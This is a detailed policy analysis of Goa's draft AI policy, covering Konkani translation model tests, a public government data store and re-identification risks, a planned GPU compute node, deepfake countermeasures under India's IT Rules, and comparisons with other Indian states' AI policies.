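In the most useful recent test, Fernandes and Patkar wrote 200 sentences in Romi Konkani, produced versions in the other two scripts, and had a range of models translate Konkani into English. They also further trained several open models on about 92,000 examples, nearly all of them Konkani lessons that Google's Gemini models had written. The table shows some of their results on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality (higher is better).

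| Model | As released | After Konkani training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 91.1 | Not tried |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.9 | Not tried |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.4 | Not tried |
| Qwen 2.5 (14 billion parameters) | 56.9 | 83.6 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 73.9 | 82.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 57.1 | 79.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion) | 49.9 | 36.9 |

The best commercial models could already translate Konkani into English fairly well in March 2026, and their makers have released newer ones since. With extra training, a free model that a small organisation could run itself performed nearly as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude. Extra training made the smallest model worse, so there is a limit to how small the starting model can be.

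The ranking was different for conversion between scripts, where the trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model beat Gemini Flash in four of the six directions. From Devanagari to Romi, it scored 80 out of 100 on a measure of matching characters and words, against 77 for Gemini, 47 for GPT-5.2 and 43 for Claude. Local work is still useful here because Goa would need this conversion to give Romi readers its official notices.

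These results call for caution because the test had only 200 sentences and Gemini's lead in translation looks too large. Gemini Flash scored 87 on BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference version. Two good human translators would rarely agree that closely, so the reference translations possibly began as Gemini output. Fernandes and Patkar also used Gemini to grade the trained models' conversation and writing. The Llama model averaged 4.4 out of 5 in Romi and Devanagari and 3.6 in Kannada, but Gemini models also generated the training material, and Gemini may well give higher scores to text in its own style.

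More importantly, the test covered translation from Konkani into English, but the gazette needs translation into Konkani. Translating into a language with little data is usually harder than translating out of it, because the model has to produce correct grammar instead of just getting the gist. The test also didn't cover speech, which matters most to people who can't read Devanagari. Goa shouldn't conclude from a high score that software can translate a notice about a subsidy deadline without a human check.

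### Adapt an existing model

Building a Konkani model from scratch would be a mistake. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text for each of its parameters (adjustable numbers). Even a modest model with 8 billion parameters would need 160 billion tokens, and people have very likely never written that much Konkani. The model would also have to learn arithmetic, medicine and how to hold a conversation from Konkani texts alone.

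An adapted model already knows these things from other languages. Fernandes and Patkar used LoRA, a method that needs little computing power because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. They expect that training the whole model on more Konkani text first would improve the results, but they didn't have the time or money to do it. This training would be a good use of state funds and of whatever Data Daan collects.

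The draft suggests the same, since it names existing systems for Goa to learn from. One is IndicTrans2, a translation model from AI4Bharat, a research group at IIT Madras. The model covers Konkani and India's 21 other officially listed languages. The Union government also backs BharatGen, a model for text, speech and images in Indian languages, which it launched in June 2025, according to The Navhind Times' *Centre launches AI model for 22 Indian languages* (2025).

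The main argument for a separate model is that it would give Goa more control. A commercial supplier can raise its prices or withdraw a model, and a department may not want to send patients' questions to a company's servers. Goa could run an open, adapted model on machines it chooses. A commercial model might still give better answers to ordinary questions about licences, so it makes sense to compare both each year on real questions from Goans. The data and the tests will stay useful longer than any one model, because a better base model will appear within months and the state can then repeat the training with the same Konkani material.

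Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that the Union government chose to build an Indian model, offered to help. The Government of Goa's undated press note *Goa AI Mission 2027 Attracts Support from Sarvam AI* reports that the company was interested in policy research, a centre of excellence and joint work on public services. Its representatives later spoke at a consultation on the AI policy, according to The Goan. It is unclear whether the offer led to a contract. The draft policy gives the language work to BHASHINI and plans its three state-funded centres of excellence for coastal, health and tourism AI, so Sarvam has no obvious role. The company could still compete to supply a base model or a voice service, and the state should test its products on the same terms as everyone else's.

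### A public store of government data

The Goa AI Kosh ("treasury") would hold anonymised government data on land, fisheries, health, tourism, climate and transport. The state chief data officer would keep a public catalogue, and departments would have to use standard formats. Developers could connect their software directly to the data, including live feeds, without negotiating a separate agreement for each use. Goa would also contribute datasets to the national AI Kosh.

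This could save startups months of work. A company that forecasts hotel bookings could combine tourist arrivals with weather and traffic counts, none of which needs to reveal anything about an individual. But published data can go unused. The page for the Panaji radio transcripts on the national platform showed three views and no downloads. The draft sensibly includes plans to count the datasets developers actively use as well as those the state publishes.

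Health and land records are much riskier because removing names often fails to make people anonymous. Suppose a file lists hospital visits by village, sex and date of birth. An 80-year span allows about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date, so in a village of 3,000 people, more than nine in ten would share theirs with no one else. A neighbour who knows someone's date of birth could look up the diagnosis. If the file gave only the year of birth, about 19 people would share each combination, but a rare disease or the date of an operation could still identify one of them.

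In 2016 Australia's health department published the medical billing records of about 2.9 million people with their names removed. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague showed in *Health Data in an Open World* (2017) that they could identify patients from public facts, such as the dates on which well-known women had given birth. Location data can also identify people. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people, roughly the population of Goa, and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95% of them.

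The draft would require every data release to have a documented method of anonymisation and an assessment of the remaining risk that someone could identify people from it. It would also limit where sensitive data, such as health, biometric and children's data, can be stored. The budget includes a line for "privacy-preserving data enclaves", secure systems in which approved researchers analyse records and take away only the results.

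The draft has no rule for using these safeguards. It sets no level of risk that would block a release, and it doesn't require health records to go into an enclave instead of the open store. Dropping separate agreements is convenient for traffic counts, but for personal records it would remove the natural place to forbid users from trying to identify people. For live feeds, assessing one day's data can't show what someone could learn by collecting the feed for a year.

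Goa's small size makes it harder to publish data without exposing people. The draft puts the number of fishing households at about 300, and even if the true figure is several times higher, a table of catches by village and boat type could reveal one family's income. Goa should first release data that doesn't describe people, publish personal data only as totals with small groups left out, and keep individual records in the enclave. Before any release, it could pay an outside team to try to identify people in the data. This would cost little, and a dataset can't be recalled once others have copied it.

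### What 100 GPUs can do

The draft proposes a "compute node" of roughly 100 GPUs, with cheaper access for Goan startups, researchers and government agencies. The state would obtain the capacity through C-DAC (the Union's supercomputing centre), the national AI system AIRAWAT, and cloud companies. Goa would then not have to own and maintain machines that quickly become outdated, and it could pay for less capacity when demand is low.

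A hundred GPUs are far too few to train a leading general model. Meta reported using 1.46 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips to train the smallest version of Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion parameters. A hundred of those chips running continuously would take about 20 months to do the same. The 70-billion-parameter version would take eight years and the largest about 35. The draft doesn't specify a type of chip, and older ones would take longer.

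Adapting a model takes very little computing power by comparison, and Goa would run out of Konkani text long before it ran out of computing power. Fernandes and Patkar went through their training examples twice. Even if every example had been as long as their setup allowed, one H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed could train the 8-billion-parameter model in roughly a day. Adding a billion word fragments of ordinary Konkani text would take the same chip less than a day and a half.

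The node would also be more than enough for most of the draft's other ideas, such as identifying fish species from photographs or forecasting demand for hotel rooms. A finished chatbot using an 8-billion-parameter model could probably run on fewer than ten modern GPUs, even if all 910,000 registered GoaOnline users asked it a question every day and got answers of about 200 words.

Cost is not the main obstacle. The IndiaAI Mission has offered GPUs at a subsidised average of around ₹65 an hour. At that rate, running 100 GPUs all year would cost about ₹5.7 crore, and the day of Konkani training would cost less than ₹2,000. It is unclear whether any of the five flagship schemes would pay for computing, the data store or the language model. Business Standard's account of the October policy mentions none of them.

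The timetable is a bigger weakness. Under the draft, the node would start operating between April 2028 and March 2029, after the Konkani model is due to be in public services and possibly just as the policy's funding ends. Startups and researchers could use rented GPUs now. A small fund of computing credits, open to anyone in Goa with a sound project, would let them start two years earlier and help the state find out whether it needs 100 GPUs.

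## Measures against deepfakes

Software that can read a government notice aloud in Konkani can also imitate a particular person's voice. The Government of Goa's April draft has a separate chapter on deepfakes, which it defines broadly as AI-made or AI-altered video, audio, images or text that misrepresent a real person, event or institution. The chapter includes a complaint procedure for victims, a fast channel to social media companies and rules for the government's own use of AI. The procedure would give victims useful support, but its deadlines are much longer than those national law already sets for platforms.

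### The dangers and the known cases

The draft treats fake intimate images, mostly of women, as the most urgent problem. A recent case in neighbouring Karnataka involved the actress Rukmini Vasanth. AI-generated pictures and clips of her in a bikini began to spread widely on social media on 22 May 2026. By 8 June the police had opened a case against 29 accounts and written to Meta, according to The Star's *Indian actress Rukmini Vasanth deepfake case* (2026). A woman who isn't famous would probably struggle to get that much police attention.

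Goa's elections are unusually vulnerable to deepfakes. Its 40 Assembly constituencies have roughly 29,000 voters each, and in 2022 a few hundred votes decided several seats. A fake recording of a candidate that reached a few villages the night before the vote could change a result.

The draft also covers fraud. *Cyber Police Warn Citizens About Deepfake Marriage Proposal Scam Using AI-Generated Identities* (Sharma, 2026) reports that police warned in June 2026 of swindlers who use AI photos, videos and cloned voices to pose as marriage prospects and then ask for money.

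The argument about tourism is more speculative. The draft warns that fabricated videos of crime or unsafe beaches could keep visitors away, but it gives no example of this happening.

Confirmed deepfake cases in Goa are hard to find. In July 2025 the Revolutionary Goans Party complained to the cyber crime police about a video linking its president's family to a bank fraud, according to The Goan's *RGP seeks action over video targeting party chief’s family* (2025). The party said the video misidentified a man connected with the fraud as the president's father, which does not require AI. In September 2026 police in the port town of Vasco registered a complaint about a fake digital poster of a woman and a minister, according to Herald Goa's *Vasco Police Register Complaint Over Alleged Fake Poster Targeting Woman and Minister* (2026). It is unclear whether its maker used AI.

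A false caption or a crude edit can hurt someone as much as a sophisticated fake. The new police desk should therefore accept complaints about any fake or intimate image without first asking how it was made.

### One complaint from start to finish

Under the draft, a student who found a fake nude picture of herself on Instagram would call 1930, the national cybercrime helpline, or file a report on the national portal, cybercrime.gov.in. Her complaint would go to a Deepfake Victim Support Desk in the Goa State Cyber Cell, with women officers for cases like hers. After she complained, the desk would have 24 hours to acknowledge the complaint, 48 hours to ask Instagram to remove the picture, and seven days to tell her how the investigation was going.

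She would also get immediate access to legal aid through the Goa State Legal Services Authority, and a referral to counselling if she needed it. She could get help or pursue a case without revealing her identity publicly. These are the best parts of the plan, because a frightened 19-year-old may care as much about having somebody to talk to as about an arrest.

However, the police's 48-hour target for a takedown request is far too long. Under the Union's rules, a platform has two hours to act on a complaint about an intimate image from the victim or anyone acting for her. If she used Instagram's own form at 8 pm on Friday, the company would have to act by 10 pm, whereas if she relied on the police, the image could still be up on Sunday night even if they met their target.

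The desk could fix this by helping her send the platform complaint during her first call. Quick removal needn't destroy the evidence, since platforms must keep removed material for 180 days for investigators. The officers could then look for copies on other sites, which is slow and upsetting work for a victim to do alone. They could point her to StopNCII.org, a free service that makes a digital fingerprint of an image on the victim's own device. It sends only the fingerprint to participating platforms, which can use it to block copies.

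The draft would measure the median time from complaint to takedown request. The police could do well on this measure by sending requests quickly, even if the platforms ignored them all. The time from complaint to removal of the picture would be a better measure.

Local police may be able to help before the desk opens. In August 2026 the South Goa police set up a cybercrime cell at every police station and another for the district, according to Herald Goa's *South Goa Police Sets Up Cybercrime Cells at Every Police Station* (2026). An officer in Margao with a one-page guide to the platforms' complaint forms could give the student most of the help needed on Friday night.

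### The 24-hour channel to platforms

The draft also has a Rapid Response Protocol, a "24-hour escalation pathway" connecting the IT department, the Cyber Cell and the platforms' safety teams. It covers intimate images made without consent, election deepfakes and impersonation of state officials. "24-hour" could mean either that somebody answers at any time of day or that requests go out within a day. Intimate images also fall under the 48-hour procedure, and the draft doesn't specify which deadline applies.

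The channel does not cover fraud or fake videos of beaches. Excluding fraud is reasonable, because a cloned voice on a phone call leaves nothing to take down. The victim needs the bank to stop the transfer, and the 1930 helpline exists partly for this. For the beach videos, the draft only requires the state to issue advisories asking platforms for faster review.

A personal contact at Meta or Google can help when a complaint form fails. But the platforms' legal duties come from Union law, and a state official's email to that contact doesn't necessarily trigger any of them.

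### What the Union rules require

The Information Technology Rules of 2021 set the duties of "intermediaries", the companies that host or carry what other people post. According to Bar and Bench (2026), the Union amended the rules on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February, to cover "synthetically generated information", or SGI. SGI is audio or visual material that someone has made or altered by computer so that it seems real. The definition excludes text, unlike Goa's, so a forged press release isn't SGI, though other laws may cover it.

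Platforms must not allow some kinds of SGI, including sexual images of children, intimate images made without consent, false documents, and depictions of a person or event that are likely to deceive. Other SGI needs a prominent label or, if it is audio, a spoken notice at the start, as the law firm JSA (2026) explains. Where technically feasible, it also needs permanent metadata (information stored inside the file) that identifies the system used to make it. Platforms with more than five million users in India must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical tools to check the answers.

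The amendment also shortened the time that platforms have to act:

| What the platform receives | Old limit | Limit since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a valid government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about intimate images, nudity or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A request to remove certain other unlawful content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

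A platform that fails to meet these duties can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection that normally spares it from liability for its users' posts. In August, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) described the three-hour limit as a proposal, but it had already been in force for almost six months.

Goa's draft gets this law partly wrong. It attributes the labels and the three-hour limit to an amendment of November 2025, but the official notice, MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025), shows that this amendment added safeguards to make removals transparent and proportionate. Labelling was still a proposal in late October 2025, according to Lokmat Times' *MeitY proposes mandatory labels, metadata tagging to combat deepfakes*. The draft also wrongly expands SGI as "Significant Grievance Indicator" and presents the three-hour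 limit as a duty of large platforms, when it covers intermediaries of every size.

The mistake matters in practice because the real November amendment limits who can send a government notice. A civil servant must generally hold the rank of joint secretary or above. A police officer must be at least a deputy inspector general and have special authorisation. The notice must give its legal basis and the exact web address. Goa's police force is small and has few officers that senior. For the three-hour limit to work even on a Sunday, the state needs to authorise an officer and a substitute and keep one of them on call at all times, which would cost almost nothing and give Goa more power than issuing advisories.

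### The duties Goa can impose on itself

Under the draft, state bodies, publicly funded bodies and their suppliers may not use AI to invent a real person's words or actions without that person's informed consent. They may not imitate an official's voice or face except in an approved campaign that discloses the imitation. They also need explicit consent before using Goans' faces or other biometric data to train generative AI.

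The first ban would stop a department from faking a farmer's praise for a scheme, but not a political party, because even a ruling party is not a state body.

Any government video, press release or ministerial statement made or edited with generative AI would carry a visible label and, where feasible, a provenance marker based on the C2PA standard. The marker is a cryptographically signed record of the file's origin and edits. If somebody changes the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

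The draft's marker is useful, but it applies to the wrong videos. If a fake clip of the Chief Minister announcing a curfew spreads on WhatsApp, people need a way to recognise his real announcements. Under the draft, an ordinary recording of him would have no marker because it wasn't made with AI. Goa should sign all its official video, starting with emergency announcements.

The draft would also require suppliers of purchased AI systems that generate text, images, audio or video to support watermarks and metadata tags. A watermark is a pattern in the output that software can detect but people usually can't. The requirement makes sense for synthetic speech and images, but it does little for text, since a clerk who rewrites a chatbot's letter will probably destroy the pattern. It may also fail for the Konkani model, because anyone who can modify an open speech model can usually switch off its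 watermark.

The public education measures are sensible but need better targeting. The state would publish a safety leaflet for tourists in Konkani, English, Hindi, Portuguese and Russian. Most visitors are Indian, so Marathi and Kannada, the languages of the neighbouring states, would reach more people than Portuguese. Campaigns for women, older people and villagers would run through village councils and women's self-help groups. This seems a better way to warn older people about cloned voices than the draft's annual Deepfake Literacy Week.

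### How well detection and labels work

The IT department plans to buy or build a detection tool for the police by 2027. The draft classes such tools as high-risk when police use them to authenticate evidence or identify suspects, and the evidence on their accuracy supports that caution.

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that people had shared online. Free detectors did far worse than on older laboratory tests. The best commercial products were right about 78% of the time for video, 82% for images and 89% for audio, while the researchers estimated that trained human analysts were right about 90% of the time. Both detectors and fakes have improved since then. Fake Konkani audio is likely to be especially hard to detect because recordings of the language are scarce.

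At 78% accuracy, how often the tool's flags are right depends on how many of the clips are fake. Suppose it is equally accurate on real and fake clips, and the police check 1,000 clips, half of them fake. It would flag 390 fakes and wrongly flag 110 real clips. If only 100 were fake, it would flag 78 of them and wrongly flag 198 real clips, so most of its alarms would be false. A detector is therefore more useful for checking clips that people have already reported as suspicious than for scanning every upload, which is closer to what the Union rules expect of large platforms.

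WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence, makes a similar criticism in *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026). It has found that detectors perform inconsistently across file types and contexts. It warns that platforms could mistake authentic footage of abuses for synthetic media and remove it, and that the rules give users no right to be told of a removal or to appeal it.

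Goa may not need its own deepfake detection tool. The Union government has already introduced two, Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, as well as SAHYOG, a central portal for removal notices, according to IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). The state could first test the Union's tools on Goan cases and spend the money it would have used to build its own on trained analysts. For intimate images, the police often don't need a detector because the two-hour rule applies whether the picture is real or fake.

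Labels fail for simpler reasons. Cropping, compressing or converting a file, or running it through another AI system, can remove them, according to an article on Mondaq, a legal news site. A screenshot doesn't preserve the metadata. The Union rules forbid platforms from letting users remove labels, but they don't require a common standard, so one platform may be unable to read another's metadata. They don't require a cryptographic signature either, which makes tampering hard to detect. Swindlers won't label their deepfakes in the first place. A missing label is therefore no evidence that a video is real, and the state's leaflets should make that clear.

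### Satire and criticism

The draft's deepfake chapter ends with a note that the policy isn't meant to restrict "lawful and clearly disclosed creative uses", including satire. But the ban on inventing people's statements, which covers publicly funded bodies, has no such exception.

The ban could affect tiatr, Goa's popular Konkani theatre, which is known for songs mocking politicians. For example, a troupe with a state grant might show an AI video, with a large label, of a minister singing about his own land deals. The note appears to allow this, but the ban forbids it unless the minister consents. The approved policy should explicitly exempt labelled satire from the ban.

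The Union rules create a broader risk of excessive deletion. SpicyIP's *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (2026) points out that the definition of SGI covers realistic depictions of any person or event and does not require harm. A separate ban applies only to depictions likely to deceive, which should protect obvious parody. But a company that has two or three hours to decide and could lose its legal protection has good reason to delete content when in doubt. Singh raises the same concern about parody and political comment.

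Recent police cases add to the pressure. In July 2026 a social media official of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party complained about a clip in which Piyush Goyal, a Union minister, appeared to talk about publicly hanging protesters. The clip, if fake, was dangerous. But the complaint also covered "objectionable content" about the Prime Minister, a much vaguer category, according to Prokerala's *Maharashtra cyber police register FIR over AI-generated videos targeting PM Modi* (2026). *PM Modi AI Deepfake Row* (Nair, 2026) reports that police in Hyderabad opened a case that month against the head of Meta in India over AI videos of the Prime Minister. The risk of a police case will probably make executives less willing to defend jokes.

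Two court challenges could change the rules. The comedian Kunal Kamra is contesting the SAHYOG portal and the content-blocking amendment in the Bombay High Court, which gave the Union government until 29 July to reply (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Gives Centre Till July 29 To Respond*). The court, whose jurisdiction includes Goa, struck down an earlier rule on government fact-checking in 2024, in a case Kamra had also brought. In November 2026, a leader of the opposition Congress party's youth wing challenged the duty to automatically find and block previously restricted content (webindia123, 2026, *Youth Congress leader moves Delhi HC against IT rules provision*). He alleges that Meta has been restricting posts about Congress leader Rahul Gandhi.

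Goa's plan has a conflict of interest because the IT department, which answers to a minister, would help run the channel for removing election deepfakes and fakes of state officials. During an election campaign, the government could ask platforms to delete damaging videos of its own members, some of which might be real. A politician caught on camera can claim that the footage is fake. Election authorities should make the requests about candidates, and the state should publish every request it sends about an official, including those that platforms refuse. The draft's annual Deepfake Harm Report would list victims, platforms and outcomes, but it would not count wrongful removals.

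The state would also require accredited journalists to disclose any use of generative AI and to follow a national code on AI content once one exists. Disclosure is a fair condition, but withdrawing accreditation over a disputed label should require an independent review, because the government decides who keeps accreditation.

### Too late for the election

The directive on synthetic media, the detection tool, the victim desk and the rapid channel all have a target of 2027. The Assembly election is due by about mid-March that year, so the state could meet the target without having any of these measures in place for the election.

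The draft's model is a rule from Kerala's State Election Commission, which required labels on AI-made election content and the removal of deepfakes within three hours. This rule wouldn't have filled the gap, because state commissions in India run only local elections, while the Election Commission of India runs Assembly elections. Goa's first real chance to copy Kerala would be its village council elections, due around August 2027.

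Voters will have some protection in the Assembly election anyway. In October 2025 the Election Commission of India told parties to label synthetic campaign material and to remove misleading fakes from their official accounts within three hours of learning about them. Anonymous accounts are harder to regulate, but the Union's two-hour rule lets a candidate complain directly about an impersonation.

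It is unclear how much of the deepfake chapter the cabinet approved in November, but the Union's deadlines apply regardless. Before the campaign begins, and without a new scheme or detection tool, the police could authorise a senior officer to send removal notices, and the IT department could publish a one-page guide in Konkani, Marathi and English to the two-hour complaint.

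## How Goa's policy compares with those of other Indian states

Kerala's election rule is one of many ideas that Goa took from other states. In two annexes to its April draft, the Government of Goa compares its plans with theirs and credits several of these states. The departmental AI officers and the public data store follow Telangana's example, and the Konkani farming advice would copy an app in Kerala. Borrowing ideas is sensible for a small state and costs little.

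The annexes describe the position in early 2026, so they were soon out of date. Goa's comparison omits Maharashtra, whose cabinet approved its AI policy on 29 April, the day Khaunte released Goa's draft, and Chhattisgarh, whose cabinet approved an AI mission in August.

The table below includes both. The details for Maharashtra come from Mhamunkar's *Maharashtra Approves AI Policy 2026 Targeting ₹10,000 Cr Investment* (2026) and Hindusthan Samachar's *Maharashtra announces its AI policy* (2026). The details for Chhattisgarh come from IANS's *Chhattisgarh Cabinet Approves Rs 500 Cr AI Mission, BEML Plant* (2026), and those for Odisha come mainly from UNI (2025) and Indian Infrastructure's *Odisha government issues operational guidelines for AI policy implementation*. Karnataka's training figure is from BioSpectrum India's *Karnataka announces AI skilling programme for 63,200 students and professionals*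 (2026). The rows for Telangana and Tamil Nadu are based on Goa's annexes, so they reflect Goan officials' reading of those policies.

| State | Date | Legal form | Public money | Training target | Support for firms | Rules on risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goa | Unveiled 22 October 2026; cabinet approval in November | Cabinet policy with five schemes | ₹250 crore over three years | 50,000 certified by 2030 | Assessments and subsidised advice for up to 600 small firms | Four risk tiers (in the draft) |
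| Maharashtra | April 2026 | Cabinet policy | ₹250 crore for a venture fund; no overall figure | 200,000 | 20% subsidy for 5,000 small firms; up to ₹1 crore per startup | Ethics framework; yearly AI readiness audits of departments |
| Chhattisgarh | August 2026 | Cabinet mission | ₹500 crore over five years | 600,000 students and 150,000 officials | Support for over 300 startups | None reported |
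| Telangana | 2024 | Government strategy | No figure | 500,000 by 2027 | Subsidised computing | Centre for responsible AI |
| Tamil Nadu | 2020 and 2024 | Ethics policy, then a five-year mission | No figure | No figure | Deep-tech startup programme | Scorecard for AI systems |
| Odisha | May 2025 | Cabinet policy with later guidelines | No figure | No figure | Pilot funding and small grants | General safeguards against bias and misuse |
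| Karnataka | 2026 | Separate funding and training programmes | No figure | 63,200 | Up to ₹1 crore per deep-tech startup | None reported |

Business Standard counts Karnataka among the states with a dedicated AI policy, but Goa's annex lists only funding programmes and research centres for that state. None of the seven programmes seems to be a statute, so the other governments face much the same limits as Goa in regulating private companies.

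### Public money and hoped-for investment

Maharashtra's figure of ₹10,000 crore and Goa's ₹250 crore measure different things. Maharashtra's is the amount of investment it wants to attract by 2031, along with more than 150,000 jobs (News On AIR, 2026). Most of that money would come from companies.

The clearest commitment of public money in Maharashtra's policy is the state's half of a ₹500 crore venture fund for AI startups. Indian Infrastructure's *Maharashtra approves AI policy with Rs 100 billion investment target* puts that share at ₹250 crore, the same as the cost of Goa's whole policy. Hindusthan Samachar reports contributions of ₹2,500 crore each from the state and industry, but this must be a misprint, because together they would be ten times the size of the fund.

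Maharashtra will have to spend much more than this to carry out its policy. It plans to provide at least 2,000 GPUs, and renting them all year at the IndiaAI Mission's average rate of ₹65 an hour would cost about ₹114 crore. It also offers companies a subsidy of up to 20% on fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery. If companies invested the full ₹10,000 crore and all of it qualified at the top rate, the state would owe ₹2,000 crore. The real bill would be lower, since some investment goes on salaries and software, but the subsidy could still be expensive if the policy succeeds in attracting companies.

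Some of the largest figures are even less certain. Bhagwat (2026), in *Maharashtra Govt, Tata Group Work On Time-Bound Roadmap*, describes a proposed $11 billion "AI Innovation City" near Navi Mumbai's airport. That is roughly ten times the Goa policy's investment target, and in September the state was still preparing a roadmap with Tata Group. Odisha has signed an agreement with Sarvam AI for a computing centre with nearly 25,000 GPUs, costing around ₹20,000 crore, according to *Odisha's Rs 20,000 Cr AI Hub*. It is unclear how much of that, if any, the state would pay.

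Chhattisgarh's ₹500 crore is directly comparable with Goa's ₹250 crore, because both are the planned cost of a government programme. It is unclear how much of Chhattisgarh's plan depends on the Union. The state wants 100 AI data laboratories and five centres of excellence. By July, the Union had approved 543 laboratories and 58 centres across India, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). Some of Chhattisgarh's could be among them.

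### Spending per resident

Goa's ₹250 crore comes to about ₹1,570 per resident over three years, or ₹520 a year. Chhattisgarh has roughly 31 million people, according to official projections from the 2011 census, so its ₹500 crore comes to about ₹160 per resident over five years, or ₹32 a year. Goa plans to spend about sixteen times as much per resident each year.

The gap in spending per resident narrows slightly once fixed costs, such as a data catalogue or a language model, are subtracted from each budget. Goa plans to spend ₹83 crore a year and Chhattisgarh ₹100 crore. If each state needed ₹40 crore a year for fixed costs, these would take up almost half of Goa's budget. Goa would still have about ₹270 a year per resident for training, equipment and subsidies, fourteen times as much as Chhattisgarh, which would have about ₹19.

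Goa is also much richer per person. Chhattisgarh's economy produced about ₹5.7 lakh crore (5.7 trillion rupees) in 2024-25, five times as much as Goa's, but the state has nearly twenty times as many people. As a share of output, Goa's AI budget is only about four times as large as Chhattisgarh's. That is still a serious commitment, but the sixteenfold difference in budget per person overstates the difference in effort.

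The figure is also a poor guide to what each resident will get. Goa wants to certify about 3% of its population and Chhattisgarh wants to train about 2.4%, similar shares despite the gap in funding. If each state spent its entire budget on training, Goa would have ₹50,000 per trainee and Chhattisgarh less than ₹7,000. Chhattisgarh is probably planning short courses for most trainees, while Goa's budget has to cover much besides training. The targets are about 1.3% of the population in Telangana, under 0.2% in Maharashtra and under 0.1% for Karnataka's new programme.

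Goa would also help more small firms relative to its population than Maharashtra would. Its 600 places are equivalent to one for every 2,650 residents, while Maharashtra's 5,000 are equivalent to about one for every 25,000. But Goa's help may be weaker, because Maharashtra offers to pay 20% of the cost of adopting AI, and Goa may have dropped its own 25% subsidy.

Goa offers startups much smaller seed grants than Maharashtra or Karnataka. Its existing startup policy caps them at ₹10 lakh, a tenth of the maximum in either state, and Maharashtra raises its limit to ₹1.25 crore for companies led by women. Goa could compete better by giving startups quick access to government pilots, which depend less on the size of the state's budget.

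### Goa's claims to be distinctive

In an annex table, Goa describes itself as the "only state" with a mandate for a Konkani model. The table also lists Goa's combined tourism, coastal and environmental agenda and its risk tiers as distinctive, but it is unclear whether "only" applies to these too. Indian states use words like "only" and "first" loosely. The same table calls Odisha the first state with a standalone AI policy, in 2025, but calls Tamil Nadu's 2020 policy the nation's oldest. Indian Infrastructure reports a minister's claim that Maharashtra will be the first state with a dedicated framework for ethical AI, although Tamil Nadu adopted one six years earlier.

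**Konkani.** Goa also claims in the table to be the "only state with a dedicated, mandated regional language AI programme". This is wrong unless "mandated" is read very narrowly. The same row lists a Tamil model, a Telugu model and Odia language projects. The Odisha Chief Minister's Office's *Odisha is taking decisive steps* (2026) describes an "Odia-first" plan for AI in schools, farming, healthcare and government services, and Tathya reports that the state has already uploaded more than 1,600 Odia literary datasets to the national platform. Maharashtra plans datasets in Marathi and tribal languages, and a centre of excellence for Marathi.

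Goa's promise to release its model as open source isn't unusual either, since Odisha's guidelines also favour open models and datasets. The narrower claim about Konkani is probably true, which is unsurprising because Goa is the only state where Konkani is the main official language.

Need is the better argument for the programme, because companies have a commercial reason to serve Marathi and Telugu speakers well but could ignore the far fewer Konkani speakers without losing much business. Goa therefore has a stronger case for paying for language work than most of the states it compares itself with.

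Goa's claim about tourism and the coast holds up best, although Goa chose an easy comparison. Two of the four other states in the policy table, Telangana and Rajasthan, have no coast. Kerala is the obvious rival, with a long coastline and a large tourist industry, but it appears only in the second annex, for farming and elections. Maharashtra also has a coast, but none of its six planned centres of excellence covers tourism or the sea.

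Some of Goa's plans are unusually specific. The draft would limit the number of tourists at each beach or heritage site and send automatic alerts when visitors exceed the limit. The IT department would set the limits with the tourism board, local councils and the national oceanography institute. Software would also estimate the daily carbon footprint of a tourist's stay. These measurements are useful for a state with so many visitors. The draft describes the alerts as a way to enforce the limits, but somebody would still have to close a road or turn visitors away.

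Goa's draft has the most detailed risk tiers of the seven, at least on paper. Odisha commits to safeguards against bias and misuse only in general terms. Maharashtra's yearly audits could be valuable, but they assess whether a department is ready for AI, not whether a particular hospital program is safe. Tamil Nadu has the closest equivalent, a scorecard called DEEP-MAX, which rates an AI system on qualities such as privacy, fairness and protection against misuse. Goa starts with what a department wants to use the system for and how badly it could hurt someone. The two approaches would work well together, since the tier could determine how high a score the system needs.

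Goa's policy sorts AI uses into risk tiers, as the European Union's AI Act already does. Goa has less in force than Tamil Nadu, whose ethics policy dates from 2020, but the tiers have influenced one decision so far. Goa wants to adapt the AI system that Andhra Pradesh uses to track pupils' learning in about 8,000 government high schools, but Goa excludes face-recognition attendance, citing its risk framework.

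Maharashtra's government installed face recognition cameras in the state legislature before it had rules for using them. Opposition members objected that this was done without consent. A minister responded by promising a committee to write procedures for the use of AI, according to Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra Govt To Set Up Expert Panel Within 30 Days* (2026). This was apparently in March, before the state cabinet approved its AI policy.

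### What followed the earlier policies

Maharashtra took six months to set up the committees that run its policy. On 28 October the government created a steering committee under its top civil servant, an executive committee to approve subsidies and a technical committee to check applications. Free Press Journal reports that the steering committee must meet at least every six months and that the executive committee will review progress every quarter. Firms probably received no subsidies under the policy before 28 October, because the executive committee didn't exist yet.

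Maharashtra moved faster in other areas. By August the state was giving 2,500 officials access to Indus, a Sarvam AI product that drafts notes, translates documents and searches old records, according to Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* (2026). This was probably faster because a government can buy an existing product without deciding which firms deserve a grant. Indus works in 22 languages. If these are India's 22 officially listed languages, they include Konkani, and Goa could test the product on its own paperwork.

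On 4 December, seven months after the cabinet's approval, the Marathi newspaper Prahaar reported ₹24 crore in funding for new AI centres of excellence in Navi Mumbai, Pune and Nagpur. The centres have yet to be built.

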